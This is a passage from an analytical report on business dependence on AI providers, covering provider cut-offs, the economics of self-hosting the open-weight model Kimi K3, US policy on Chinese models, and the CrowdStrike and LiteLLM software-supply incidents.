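Two decisions in 2025 affected customers without any government involvement. In early June, Anthropic cut most of the direct access to Claude that it sold to Windsurf, a coding tool. Varun Mohan, Windsurf's chief executive, said the company had less than five days' notice and had wanted to pay for the full capacity. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf for $3 billion, and Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also said Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to save it for long-term customers.

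Windsurf bought some capacity from other hosts, offered Google's Gemini at a discount, and let users connect their own Anthropic accounts. The OpenAI deal collapsed in July. Cognition, another coding company, bought Windsurf, and Claude returned about six weeks after Anthropic had cut access. Developers who paid Windsurf for Claude had no contract with Anthropic for this access and no say in the proposed sale to OpenAI that had put it at risk.

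On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT the same day. Many users complained, some because they had built routines around GPT-4o and others because they missed its manner. Altman promised within a day to bring it back for paying users, and did so almost at once. Businesses that used GPT-4o through OpenAI's API never lost access. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026 with two weeks' notice, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day.

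Self-hosting prevents this kind of loss better than any other in this section, as long as the user chose an open-weight model beforehand.

### The events compared

The table includes the export-control order of June 2026. In the last column, "self-hosting" means the user was already running an open-weight model from a different developer.

| Event | Notice | Interruption | Users affected | Would self-hosting have prevented the harm? |
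|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board dismisses Altman, November 2023 | None | None, but five days of uncertainty | Potentially all OpenAI customers; over 100 contacted a rival | Yes, the hurried search for a backup |
| Anthropic cuts Windsurf's access, June 2025 | Under five days | About six weeks, partial | Windsurf users without their own Anthropic account | Only for coding that the open-weight model did well enough |
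| OpenAI removes GPT-4o from ChatGPT, August 2025 | None | A day or so for paying users; permanent for free users | ChatGPT users who preferred GPT-4o | Yes, if the user was content with the open-weight model |
| President and Pentagon ban Claude, February 2026 | None at some agencies; up to six months at the Pentagon | 27 days until the injunction; continuing for defence contracts | Federal agencies and their contractors | Yes, if the government accepted the other developer |
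| Export-control order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | None | Nearly 19 days for Fable 5 | All Fable 5 users and most Mythos 5 users | Not for work that only these models could do |

Most of the harm came from short notice. Only the Pentagon, which was a party to the dispute, had enough time to replace a model in an orderly way.

A firm can't use these events to estimate how often to expect such an interruption. Five events at two companies in three years is nearly one per company per year. Across all the language model developers the OECD counts, perhaps 28 on average over the period, the rate is about one per company every 17 years. Neither figure is usable, because the table contains only disputes that made the news, and there may be no public record when a provider closes a small firm's account. The events aren't independent either, since the last two both involved Anthropic and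 the same administration within four months.

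## Running an open-weight model in-house: Kimi K3

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that came close to the best American ones on many tests. Eleven days later Moonshot published the weights, so anyone could download K3 and keep it. Users of Fable 5 had no copy of their own when Anthropic had to turn it off a month earlier. But few organisations own machines that can run K3, and most of its users access it through a hosting company or Moonshot's own service.

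### Memory, chips and licence

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to its model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so most of its parameters are divided into blocks called experts. K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token (a word or piece of a word), so it processes each token with only 104 billion parameters, about 4% of the total. The next token may use different experts, so all of them have to stay in memory. K3 therefore needs about as much arithmetic per token as a model with 104 billion parameters, but about 27 times as much memory.

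Moonshot trained K3 to work with most of its weights rounded to four bits each. At that precision, its 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 1.4 terabytes. The download is slightly larger, at 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), partly because some of the weights are stored at higher precision.

Most AI servers now in use don't have enough memory to run Kimi K3 on their own. A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, for example, has about 1.1 terabytes. Thunder Compute, which rents out graphics processors, says that no single machine has enough, but the model card lists one Dell server as compatible. Its eight newer B300 chips have about 2.3 terabytes in total, which leaves roughly 0.7 terabytes for conversations in progress after the model is loaded.

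One server may be enough to run K3, but not efficiently. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips working together, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*. To produce a token, the chips must read the chosen experts' weights from memory. If many users' requests need the same expert at the same time, the chips can read its weights once for all of them. A host with thousands of customers can keep every expert busy, but a firm with 50 employees pays for the same memory and leaves most of it idle.

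The licence lets organisations run K3 internally without paying. A company that sells access to models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates have had revenue above $20 million in any 12 months. Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* calls this threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud company that resells models is above it. Moonshot's licence for the previous generation, K2, only required large commercial users to display the model's name.

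Customers who can't run K3 themselves can still choose among several suppliers. On the day Moonshot published the weights, seven hosts were already selling K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many AI services. Most charged the same price as Moonshot. The other hosts were useful from the start because Moonshot was short of computing power and had to stop accepting new customers for a time after the launch.

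### K3 against closed models

Moonshot reports that K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on all nine coding tests in the model card and the stronger Claude Fable 5 on three. One of those three was SWE-Marathon, a set of very long programming tasks, where K3 scored 42 and Fable 5 scored 35. However, Fable's safety filters had sent 35% of the tasks to a weaker model. A customer would have received the weaker model's work too, so the result still matters to customers, but it is weak evidence of which model is more capable.

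Independent tests put K3 just behind the best closed models for office work. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, gave it 57 on its general index, about the same as Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. K3 came second to Fable 5 on a private set of tasks that involve producing spreadsheets and presentations from thousands of files.

Artificial Analysis (2026) found that K3 also answered more questions correctly on a test of factual knowledge than its predecessor, Kimi K2.6 (46% compared with 33%), but was more likely to guess. When K3 didn't give a correct answer, it gave a wrong one 51% of the time instead of declining to answer, up from 39% for K2.6. About 28% of all K3's responses were therefore wrong, compared with 26% for K2.6, so a firm that upgraded would get more correct answers but no fewer wrong ones.

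The gap is much wider in computer security. Two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested K3 before Moonshot published the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests. In the first, each model had to write working attacks exploiting 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The best American models ran their own code on the target, the most serious outcome, in 20 cases on average, while K3 did so in none. The second was a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at such work.

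AISI and CAISI turned off the American models' safeguards for these tests, so a paying customer would get less from those models. The tests also cover only a small part of one field. But they suggest that K3 could not have replaced Mythos 5 for the security teams that lost it in June, even if Moonshot had released K3 in time.

Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that open-weight models were an average of four months behind closed ones between January and May 2026, up from three months the year before. They used an index that combines many benchmarks. But Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that AISI found a shrinking lag in security tasks, from between 6 and 10 months through most of 2025 to between 4 and 7 months in 2026. Clark works at Anthropic, but the measurements are AISI's.

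These two trends don't necessarily conflict, because the differences are small and the measurements imprecise. Epoch AI, which publishes the index that Edwards and Emberson used, gives Kimi K2.6 a score of 152, with a plausible range from 148 to 159. That 11-point range is wider than the average 8-point gap between open and closed models. Benchmarks may also overstate how capable open-weight models are. Zvi argues in *On Kimi K3* that K3 does better on benchmarks than in practical use, and that an unofficial estimate of its score on Epoch AI's index was no higher than the trend among Chinese models would predict.

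There seem to be no published independent tests of K3 against the closed models of late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra, but release dates allow a rough estimate of the gap. If K3 was level with GPT-5.5, which came out on 23 April, it was about three months behind when it appeared in July and more than seven months behind by early December. A provider's customers usually get a better model without doing anything, but a self-hosted copy keeps falling further behind until its owner replaces it.

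### Self-hosting at two firms

For a firm that wants K3, the choice between a host and its own machines depends mostly on volume. Suppose that a host charges *p* per million tokens, and that the firm's own machines cost *F* a month however much it uses them, plus *c* for each million tokens. If the firm processes *V* million tokens a month, a host costs *pV* and self-hosting costs *F* + *cV*. The two are equal when

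*V* = *F* / (*p* − *c*)

Moonshot charges, per million tokens, $3 for new input, $0.30 for input that its servers have recently processed and stored, and $15 for output. If three-quarters of a firm's tokens are new input and the rest are output, *p* is 0.75 × $3 + 0.25 × $15, or $6.

The table applies this to two imaginary firms whose employees each use a million tokens per working day. It assumes that a server with eight chips costs $500,000, that eight such servers with a fast network cost $5 million, and that both last four years. These prices, like those for power and staff, are rough assumptions rather than quotes. The extra electricity the machines use when busy is cheap, so *c* is only $0.10.

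| | Small firm | Large firm |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 50 | 3,000 |
| Machines | 1 server, 8 chips | 8 servers, 64 chips |
| Hardware, per month | $10,400 | $104,000 |
| Power and space, per month | $3,600 | $36,000 |
| Technical staff, per month | $11,000 | $60,000 |
| Fixed monthly cost, *F* | $25,000 | $200,000 |
| Break-even volume, per month | 4.2 billion tokens | 33.9 billion tokens |
| Actual volume, per month | 1.05 billion tokens | 63 billion tokens |
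| Monthly bill from a host | $6,300 | $378,000 |
| Monthly cost of self-hosting | $25,100 | $206,300 |

The small firm would pay four times as much to run K3 itself, while the large firm would save nearly half. The large firm has 60 times as many employees but only eight times the fixed cost, because it keeps its machines much busier. This assumes that 64 chips can handle the large firm's busiest hour. If all the work arrives during an eight-hour day, the chips would have to process about 100,000 tokens a second during those hours and would sit idle overnight.

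The type of work can reverse the large firm's result. A coding agent sends the same files to the model repeatedly, so most of its input qualifies for the $0.30 price. If 80% of the tokens are stored input, 15% new input and 5% output, *p* falls to $1.44 and the break-even volume rises to about 149 billion tokens a month. At 63 billion, the large firm would pay a host $91,000, less than half of what its own machines cost. But agents also use far more tokens than people do, so a firm that relied on them heavily might still pass the new threshold.

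Neither firm in the table has spare machines. To keep its service running through a fire or power cut, the large firm would need a second set, which would usually sit idle. This would raise its fixed cost to $340,000 and its break-even volume to 57.6 billion tokens, and reduce its saving compared with using a host from $172,000 a month to $32,000. For the small firm, a second server would raise the break-even volume to 6.6 billion tokens, more than six times what it uses.

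A firm could also keep using a closed model and own machines only as a backup. The machines would save almost nothing in fees, so no volume of use would recover their cost, and the firm would be paying only for protection against outages. Assuming the 43.8 hours of yearly downtime used earlier for one provider, the small firm would pay $300,000 a year, or about $137 per employee for each hour of outage. The large firm would pay about $18 per employee-hour, which could be reasonable if its staff can do little without AI, but is poor value if they can do other work, such as writing emails, until the service returns.

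Buying K3 from a host as a backup costs far less than a $500,000 server. Even if all the downtime fell during working hours, the small firm would use about 270 million tokens from the host and pay about $1,600 a year. The host might fail at the same time as the firm's usual provider, but for ordinary outages it is still much better value. The server is worth considering only if the firm fears an event that would also stop the hosts, or if it can't send its data to anyone else.

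Using a smaller model would reduce the cost of running AI in-house more than cheaper chips would. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b fits on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Epoch AI scores it at 141, about the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading closed model in early 2025, while GPT-5.5 scores 158. During an outage, gpt-oss-120b could summarise documents and draft replies for a small firm at a small fraction of K3's cost, though a long programming job would probably have to wait until the outage ended.

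Few organisations seem likely to run K3 on their own machines. The Standard's *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3* cites an earlier Reuters report that most users would find the hardware too expensive. Outlook Business' *China's Moonshot seeks revenue sharing deals with US tech giants* reports that analysts expect the same, and that Moonshot is negotiating for a share of the revenue when large American cloud companies sell K3.

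### Why buyers pay more for closed models

Before K3, customers could already save a great deal by using hosted open-weight models, without buying any hardware, but most did not. In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025), Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue combined prices and usage on OpenRouter with benchmark scores. They found that closed models handled about 80% of the tokens, even though they cost roughly six times as much on average and open-weight models reached around 90% of their performance.

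Nagle and Yue then calculated that the average price would fall by more than 70% if customers switched from a closed model whenever an open-weight one was cheaper and at least as good on the benchmarks. Extrapolating to the whole market, they estimate that this would have saved customers about $25 billion in 2025. They suggest that customers did not switch because of switching costs, loyalty to familiar brands and a lack of information.

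The result is striking because OpenRouter's users can switch models by changing a line of code, without signing a new contract. The average business probably faces higher barriers to switching. But OpenRouter can't observe self-hosted models, so the study leaves out some of the most committed users of open weights.

The $25 billion figure is based on the assumption that benchmarks measure what customers want. If Zvi is right that open-weight models do worse in practice than on tests, some of the customers who appear to be wasting money are paying for quality that benchmarks don't measure. Others may be paying for technical support, or for a supplier they can hold responsible for failures.

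K3 also has much less of a price advantage than the models in that study. Artificial Analysis found that K3 costs $0.94 per task on its index, compared with $1.04 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $1.80 for Opus 4.8. The ten cents saved by choosing K3 over GPT-5.6 Sol pays for about six seconds of work by an employee who costs $60 an hour. GPT-5.6 Sol is therefore cheaper overall if it spares that employee even one small correction per task, which makes control a stronger reason than price to choose K3.

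### The July 2026 letter

A week after K3's release, 25 companies and organisations published an open letter defending open-weight models. The letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), does not mention Moonshot or China, but Washington was then debating whether to restrict Chinese models. Microsoft's copy of the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists more than 270 organisations that had signed by 3 August.

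The letter argues that open weights give customers control, because an organisation can hold its own data, adapt a model to its needs and run it wherever it likes, without being locked into one provider. It also argues that open weights increase competition, because many companies can build on the same model and sell services around it. It warns that relying on a few closed models creates "a small number of single points of failure".

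Control is the strongest argument for running K3 in-house, because a downloaded copy would keep working through a boardroom crisis at the developer, a change in terms or an order like the one that withdrew Fable 5. A firm needs suitable machines to get the full benefit, but one that uses a hosting company can at least switch to another.

The claim about competition is true of models in general but less true of K3. Seven hosts offered it on the first day, yet most charged the same price. This may be because large hosts have to make a deal with Moonshot, which would give them similar costs and less room to undercut each other than if they could simply download the model.

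Open weights remove some single points of failure but not others. If Moonshot's service goes down, other hosts can keep serving K3. But most hosts depend on Nvidia's chips and the same few clouds, and users of the same weights share any flaws in them. According to the letter, many researchers can examine an open model and repair such flaws. That helps only if users install the repaired version, and nobody can make them.

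The letter concedes that developers lose control of weights after publishing them and that modified versions are hard to trace, but argues that defenders need access to models as good as the ones attackers use. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which did not sign, disputed that this access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

Most signatories would profit from what they recommend. Shepard (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*, observes that wider use of open-weight models could raise sales of Nvidia's chips. According to Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, Nvidia also has a strategic reason to support these models, because its biggest AI customers are designing their own chips and it would like to have many smaller customers. Dell sells servers that run K3. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all signatories,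 rent out the machines on which most users would run an open-weight model. Replit, which builds its coding products on other companies' models, told Forlini that it welcomes the pressure Chinese models put on prices.

OpenAI's signature is harder to explain this way, since the company mainly sells access to closed models. It signed over the following weekend, along with Google and SpaceX, according to *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* (Constantin, 2026). Forlini suggests that OpenAI may worry about a government deciding which models companies can sell.

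A chip maker can still be right that customers benefit from owning their models. But the letter doesn't discuss hardware costs, and its signatories have little reason to mention that self-hosting K3 would cost a small firm four times as much as paying a host to run it.

### Washington considers a ban

American officials were considering limits on Chinese models well before K3. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the administration discussed an executive order in 2025 that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. In June 2026 a panel of several agencies approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, a trade blacklist. Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that the administration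 held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

Stan (2026) reported in *White House* that a White House official said Moonshot had built Kimi K3 with banned Nvidia chips and by distilling American models, which means training K3 on their answers. Nvidia's chief executive disputed the claim. Officials then debated imposing sanctions on Chinese developers, adding them to the trade blacklist and banning American cloud companies from doing business with them, according to New York Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*.

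The administration dropped these measures for the time being after technology companies objected, and turned to making American models more competitive. The framework it completed in early August for testing new models excludes open models. Zhou (2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*) found in mid-October that the administration had still not put the Chinese developers on the Entity List over distillation or banned their models from the commercial market.

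Practical difficulty may have mattered as much as lobbying. Uko (2026) points out in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* that a ban on weights anyone can download would be nearly impossible to enforce. A ban might also fail in court. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official cited by Interconnected, thinks a judge could treat a download as "information" that the government's trade powers don't cover.

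Moonshot's licence weakens this protection for hosts. A cloud company that signs a contract and shares revenue with Moonshot is plainly doing business with a Chinese firm, so sanctions could stop it. A government could therefore cut off the customers who use K3 through cloud companies with a single order to a few hosts. A company that has downloaded the same weights for internal use has no such contract, so that order wouldn't cut it off.

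Congress is considering narrower limits. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on 1 October, would stop federal agencies from buying or using Chinese models or software built on them. A section of the Senate's draft defence bill would bar the Pentagon from using models from Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and others, including models made by retraining or compressing theirs. Neither was law when Zhou wrote. If they pass, a software company with a product built on K3 could lose its government customers even if it runs the model on its own machines, much as contractors lost the use of Claude on defence work.

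The table shows how each measure would affect an American firm that uses K3.

| Measure | K3 from an American host | A downloaded copy on the firm's own hardware | Moonshot's next model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions on Moonshot (considered in July) | Stops at hosts that need a contract | Probably works, though no court has ruled | Legally risky to adopt |
| Ban on American clouds dealing with Moonshot (considered in July) | Stops | Works | Only by download |
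| Limits on federal purchasing (before Congress) | Works, except for federal customers | Works, except for federal customers | Works, except for federal customers |
| Rule on remote use of American chips (issued in November) | Works | Works | May arrive later |

A November report from two House committees describes open-weight models as a Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent, and says that China has now begun to charge for them (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Its foreword compares the models to Huawei and ZTE telecoms equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and which took years and billions of dollars to remove.

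The licence for K3 supports the point about charging. The comparison with Huawei is weaker, because replacing a model takes new prompts and tests but no physical work on masts. The report's finding that much of the use is hard to track is more troubling. Officials who ordered firms to remove Chinese models would have trouble telling whether they had done so, and a firm might not know that a supplier's product contains one.

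### Keeping a copy and getting the next one

A downloaded copy of K3 will keep working whatever happens to Moonshot, as long as its owner has the machines and software to run it. That software comes from other developers and can fail or contain flaws. Owning a copy of K3 doesn't entitle a firm to better models, so a firm that wants to stay close to the frontier still depends on someone to publish them.

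US chip restrictions may delay Moonshot's next model. On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced American chips remotely, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Ten days later, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases, and that the gap would probably grow to 12 months or more if the company lost all its computing capacity abroad.

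For a firm that runs only Moonshot's models, this could matter more than a week of outages. Suppose each new release starts four months behind the closed models. Just before the next release, the firm's copy would be ten months behind if Moonshot releases a model every six months, and 16 months behind if it releases one every 12 months. The longer lag would make little difference to a program that sorts invoices, but software that searches for security flaws might miss one that a newer model would have found.

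Distillation may also become harder. According to Zhou, Anthropic introduced measures against it in October and says they cut the amount of Claude's reasoning that outsiders can copy by 90% to 99%. If K3 owed much of its ability to American models, as the White House alleges, its successor may improve more slowly.

Moonshot could also decide not to publish its next weights. According to Interconnected, its first Kimi model was closed, and it opened later ones because the first attracted little interest. Moonshot now has plenty of attention, plans to sell shares to the public and has already tightened its licence once. Another Chinese developer, Alibaba, has tried keeping its most advanced Qwen model on its own cloud.

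Users of K3 can move to whichever developer publishes the best weights next instead of waiting for Moonshot, and the machines that run K3 should be able to run most smaller models. DeepSeek and Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.2, are obvious candidates. In the United States, the start-up Reflection AI released its first open-weight model, Beam, in October. Beam has 501 billion parameters, less than a fifth as many as K3, so it needs far less memory. Nvidia has invested about $800 million in Reflection AI.

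But the strongest open-weight developers are nearly all Chinese. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that there is "a huge overlap" between the best open models and the best Chinese ones. The November rule applies to all Chinese AI firms, and so would a decision in Beijing to stop them from publishing weights. A firm that counts four Chinese developers as four independent sources of future models makes the same mistake as one that pays for two AI services hosted in the same data centre. American open-weight models would provide real diversity, but the House committees concluded that the United States still has none that competes on both price and performance.

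## Shared software on customers' own machines: CrowdStrike and LiteLLM

On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike, an American security company, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines, banks and hospitals lost the use of computers in their own offices because CrowdStrike could change part of the software on them at any time. In March 2026 attackers put password-stealing code into LiteLLM, a free library that many companies use to switch between AI providers. An organisation that runs a model on its own hardware still depends on outside software like this.

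### How one file crashed Windows

CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, monitors computers for signs of an attack. It runs a program called the sensor on each machine. The sensor runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can track every program that starts and every file that changes. An error in an ordinary program usually crashes only that program, but an error in the kernel stops the whole computer.

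CrowdStrike released new versions of the sensor in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It also sent small content files that described new attack techniques for the sensor to look for. It did this 10 to 12 times a day, according to CRN's *CrowdStrike Exec*. CrowdStrike treated these files as data rather than code, so it sent them to all customers at once, and customers could not delay them.

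CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch that had been in the sensor since February. A new feature compared activity on the computer with patterns in a content file called Channel File 291. The feature's definition listed 21 inputs, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. Nobody noticed for almost five months, partly because the patterns in the tests and the early files all had a wildcard in the 21st place. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never had to look up the missing value.

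One of the patterns that CrowdStrike released on 19 July had a specific value there instead. The company's checking program also counted 21 inputs, so it passed the file. When the sensor tried to read the 21st value, it went past the end of its list of 20 to an invalid memory address, and Windows crashed. The code had no bounds check, a routine test that would have stopped it from reading past the end of the list.

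The file was live from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Windows machines with a recent sensor crashed if they received it during those 78 minutes. Computers switched off for the night did not crash, and neither did Macs or Linux machines.

Cloudflare's outage sixteen months later also came from a small data file that spread quickly and exceeded a limit in the program reading it.

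### Why repair took days

CrowdStrike withdrew the file quickly, but a crashed machine could not easily receive the corrected one. The sensor starts early when Windows boots, so many machines crashed again at each restart. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) advised users to plug in a network cable and restart, in case the computer downloaded the correction before it crashed. If that failed, someone had to delete the file by hand. If the disk was encrypted with BitLocker, Windows' own encryption tool, they might also need that machine's recovery key. A firm that kept its keys on a crashed server would have had to repair that server first.

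If each repair took 15 minutes, 8.5 million repairs would take about 2.1 million hours, or more than a thousand years of full-time work for one person. In October 2025, Amazon's engineers restored the missing database address for all their customers with one repair, although the knock-on faults took another twelve hours to resolve. CrowdStrike began offering automated repairs on 22 July 2024. Over 97% of its Windows sensors were back online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July.

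Rented machines were easier to repair than laptops. A technician working remotely could detach a virtual machine's disk, attach it to another machine to delete the file, and then reattach it to the original, or could restore a copy from before the update. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) found that industries relying on physical computers took longer to recover than those based in the cloud. Owning the hardware can therefore slow recovery when the fault is in shared software.

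### Losses

The 8.5 million machines were less than 1% of all Windows computers, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). But many did important work. More than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, used CrowdStrike. Parametrix estimates that the failure disrupted about a quarter of the Fortune 500, including every airline on the list. Passengers therefore could not easily rebook with a competitor.

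Parametrix estimated the direct losses of Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. That is 8 to 11 times its estimate for the Amazon failure, even though the Amazon figure covered US companies of every size. *CrowdStrike Disruption* (Cappelletti, 2024) lists the largest shares as $1.94 billion in healthcare, $1.15 billion in finance and $0.86 billion in air travel. Delta Air Lines claimed it lost $500 million, while CrowdStrike said its contract limited what it owed Delta to less than $10 million.

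Estimates of the insured losses vary widely. Parametrix expected insurers to pay 10% to 20% of its total, or $0.54 billion to $1.08 billion. CyberCube estimated $400 million to $1.5 billion, according to CIO Dive. An early estimate from the rating agency Fitch put worldwide insured losses in the mid-to-high single-digit billions of dollars.

*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* reports downtime in nearly 1,100 services at 759 American hospitals, based on monitoring of the hospitals' internet addresses. About 58% of those services were non-clinical or impossible to classify, so the count doesn't show how many patients missed care. Parametrix notes that healthcare providers are usually less exposed to failures at Amazon, Microsoft and Google. If that is because they keep more of their own computers, doing so didn't protect them from a common-cause failure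 in software those computers shared.

### What CrowdStrike and Microsoft have changed

CrowdStrike added the missing bounds check and corrected the number of inputs within weeks. Those fixes prevent the same crash, but CrowdStrike's changes to how it releases files matter more for unforeseen faults. It now sends each content file to a small group of machines first, then to larger groups if nothing breaks. Customers can also choose when and where to install the files. If CrowdStrike had sent the 19 July file to 1% of machines first and waited two hours before continuing, about 85,000 computers would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

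Releasing updates in phases means customers in the last group wait longer for protection against a new attack, but the practice was already customary in 2024, according to heise online's *One year after the Crowdstrike disaster*. According to CrowdStrike's *One Year Later*, the sensor now also detects when a computer keeps crashing and switches it into safe mode without anyone having to visit it.

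Microsoft now expects security companies to release updates gradually, and has added a tool called Quick Machine Recovery, which downloads a repair to computers that can't start. On the Pro and Enterprise editions of Windows 11, the tool is off until an administrator turns it on. A dental practice with ten computers and no administrator may not know it exists.

Microsoft has also given security products a way to work outside the kernel. The new platform became generally available on 17 November 2026, according to Microsoft's *What's next*, and CrowdStrike plans to support it in Falcon in the first quarter of 2027. But a CrowdStrike executive described it as a way to "augment the kernel-level protection" that Falcon already has. So Falcon will apparently keep some code in the kernel, where a bad update could still crash Windows.

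### The LiteLLM compromise

A company that uses Claude, ChatGPT and a local model would normally have to write separate code for each. With LiteLLM, the company's software sends every request in the same format, and LiteLLM translates it for the chosen model. LiteLLM can also run as a gateway, the kind of program some firms use to switch providers during an outage. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, from the software company Mozilla.ai, puts LiteLLM's downloads at over 95 million a month.

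Many firms therefore use LiteLLM to depend less on any one provider. But a gateway needs an access key for every provider it calls, so a firm with accounts at three providers may keep all three keys in one place.

Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the attack on LiteLLM to 19 March, when attackers compromised Trivy, a separate program that checks software for security flaws. LiteLLM's developers ran Trivy automatically whenever they prepared a release. The compromised Trivy apparently let the attackers steal the credentials for publishing LiteLLM on PyPI, the public index from which programmers install Python software.

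On 24 March the attackers uploaded two tampered versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, directly to PyPI. They did not change the public source code on GitHub, so inspecting it would not have revealed the tampering. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malicious code looked for cloud access keys, database passwords and the keys that engineers use to log in to servers. It sent any it found to an address that looked like LiteLLM's but did not belong to the project.

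Version 1.82.8 also contained a file that runs whenever Python starts, even for programs that don't use LiteLLM. A bug in the attackers' code made it launch more and more copies of itself. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* reports that this crashed a computer at the research company FutureSearch, which led its staff to discover the attack. Without the bug, the theft might have continued for much longer. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes hundreds of automated accounts flooding the public discussion on GitHub. Integrity360 says the attackers used a maintainer's stolen account to close the discussion.

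LiteLLM's notice says the versions were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes, and Integrity360's timeline implies almost three hours. PyPI's figure is more credible because PyPI runs the index and received the first complaint only after 1 hour and 19 minutes.

People and automated systems downloaded the tampered versions more than 119,000 times. LiteLLM is usually installed about 1,700 times a minute, or roughly 258,000 times in 152 minutes. PyPI concludes that 40% to 50% of installations were "unpinned", meaning they took the newest version instead of a specific one. The number of victims was probably much lower than 119,000, because a company's test system may install the same package dozens of times a day.

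Some victims had never chosen LiteLLM, because other programs, such as tools for building AI agents, install it as a component. Users of those programs may not have known it was there. Anyone who had installed an older version and did not upgrade that day was safe. Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made copy of the gateway with a set version of each component, were also safe.

The attack did its harm without stopping the software, unlike the CrowdStrike failure. LiteLLM told users of the tampered versions to treat every password and key on the machine as stolen. A firm using three AI providers for safety might have had to replace its keys for all three at once. Attackers can also use stolen keys to tamper with more software. Three days later, PyPI removed two malicious versions of telnyx, another Python package. Datadog links those versions to the same campaign.

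### What a self-hosted model still shares

An organisation that runs Kimi K3 on its own hardware still uses many components that thousands of others also use. The chips need a driver, a program that lets the operating system control them. A serving program such as vLLM or Ollama loads the weights and answers requests. The weights usually come from a download site such as Hugging Face.

The table separates a supplier that disappears from one that releases a faulty or tampered version. It applies to an organisation that has saved its own copies of the weights and software.

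| Shared component | If the supplier disappears | If the supplier releases a bad version |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | The system keeps running, but spare parts become scarce | Only newly bought chips have the fault |
| Chip drivers | The system keeps running, without updates | It may fail when the owner installs the update |
| Serving program (vLLM, Ollama) | The system keeps running, without updates | It may fail or leak data when the owner installs the update |
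| Model download site | The system keeps running | Only new downloads are bad |
| Base model | The system keeps running, but the model becomes outdated | Only users who switch to the new version have the fault |
| Gateway library (LiteLLM) | The system keeps running, without updates | It may leak keys when the owner installs the update |
| Security software that updates itself | The system keeps running, with outdated protection | The system may stop within minutes |

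The main advantage of self-hosting, shown in the middle column, is easy to lose. Some systems download the weights again whenever they start on a new machine, so an outage at the download site can stop them from restarting after a crash or adding machines when demand rises.

For most components, a bad version does no harm until the owner installs it. But many owners let software update itself, which gives the supplier much the same power CrowdStrike had in 2024.

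Some flaws are in every copy from the start, so an attacker who finds one can use it immediately, without waiting for anyone to install an update. *Silent Brothers*, a study of computers that run Ollama, warns of this danger. SentinelLABS, the research arm of a security company, published it in early 2026. Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 were the three most common model families however the researchers counted, and 48% of the computers used the same compressed file format. SentinelLABS calls this a monoculture.

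A shared flaw is still hypothetical, since SentinelLABS doesn't report one. Differences in firewalls and settings might also limit the damage, as Schneier observed of the Storm worm. But many of the computers in this study had little protection.

### Servers left open to the internet

In scans covering 293 days, SentinelLABS and Censys, a company that scans the internet, found 175,108 computers in 130 countries that were running Ollama and accessible to anyone online. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but one change to its settings opens it to the internet, often without a password.

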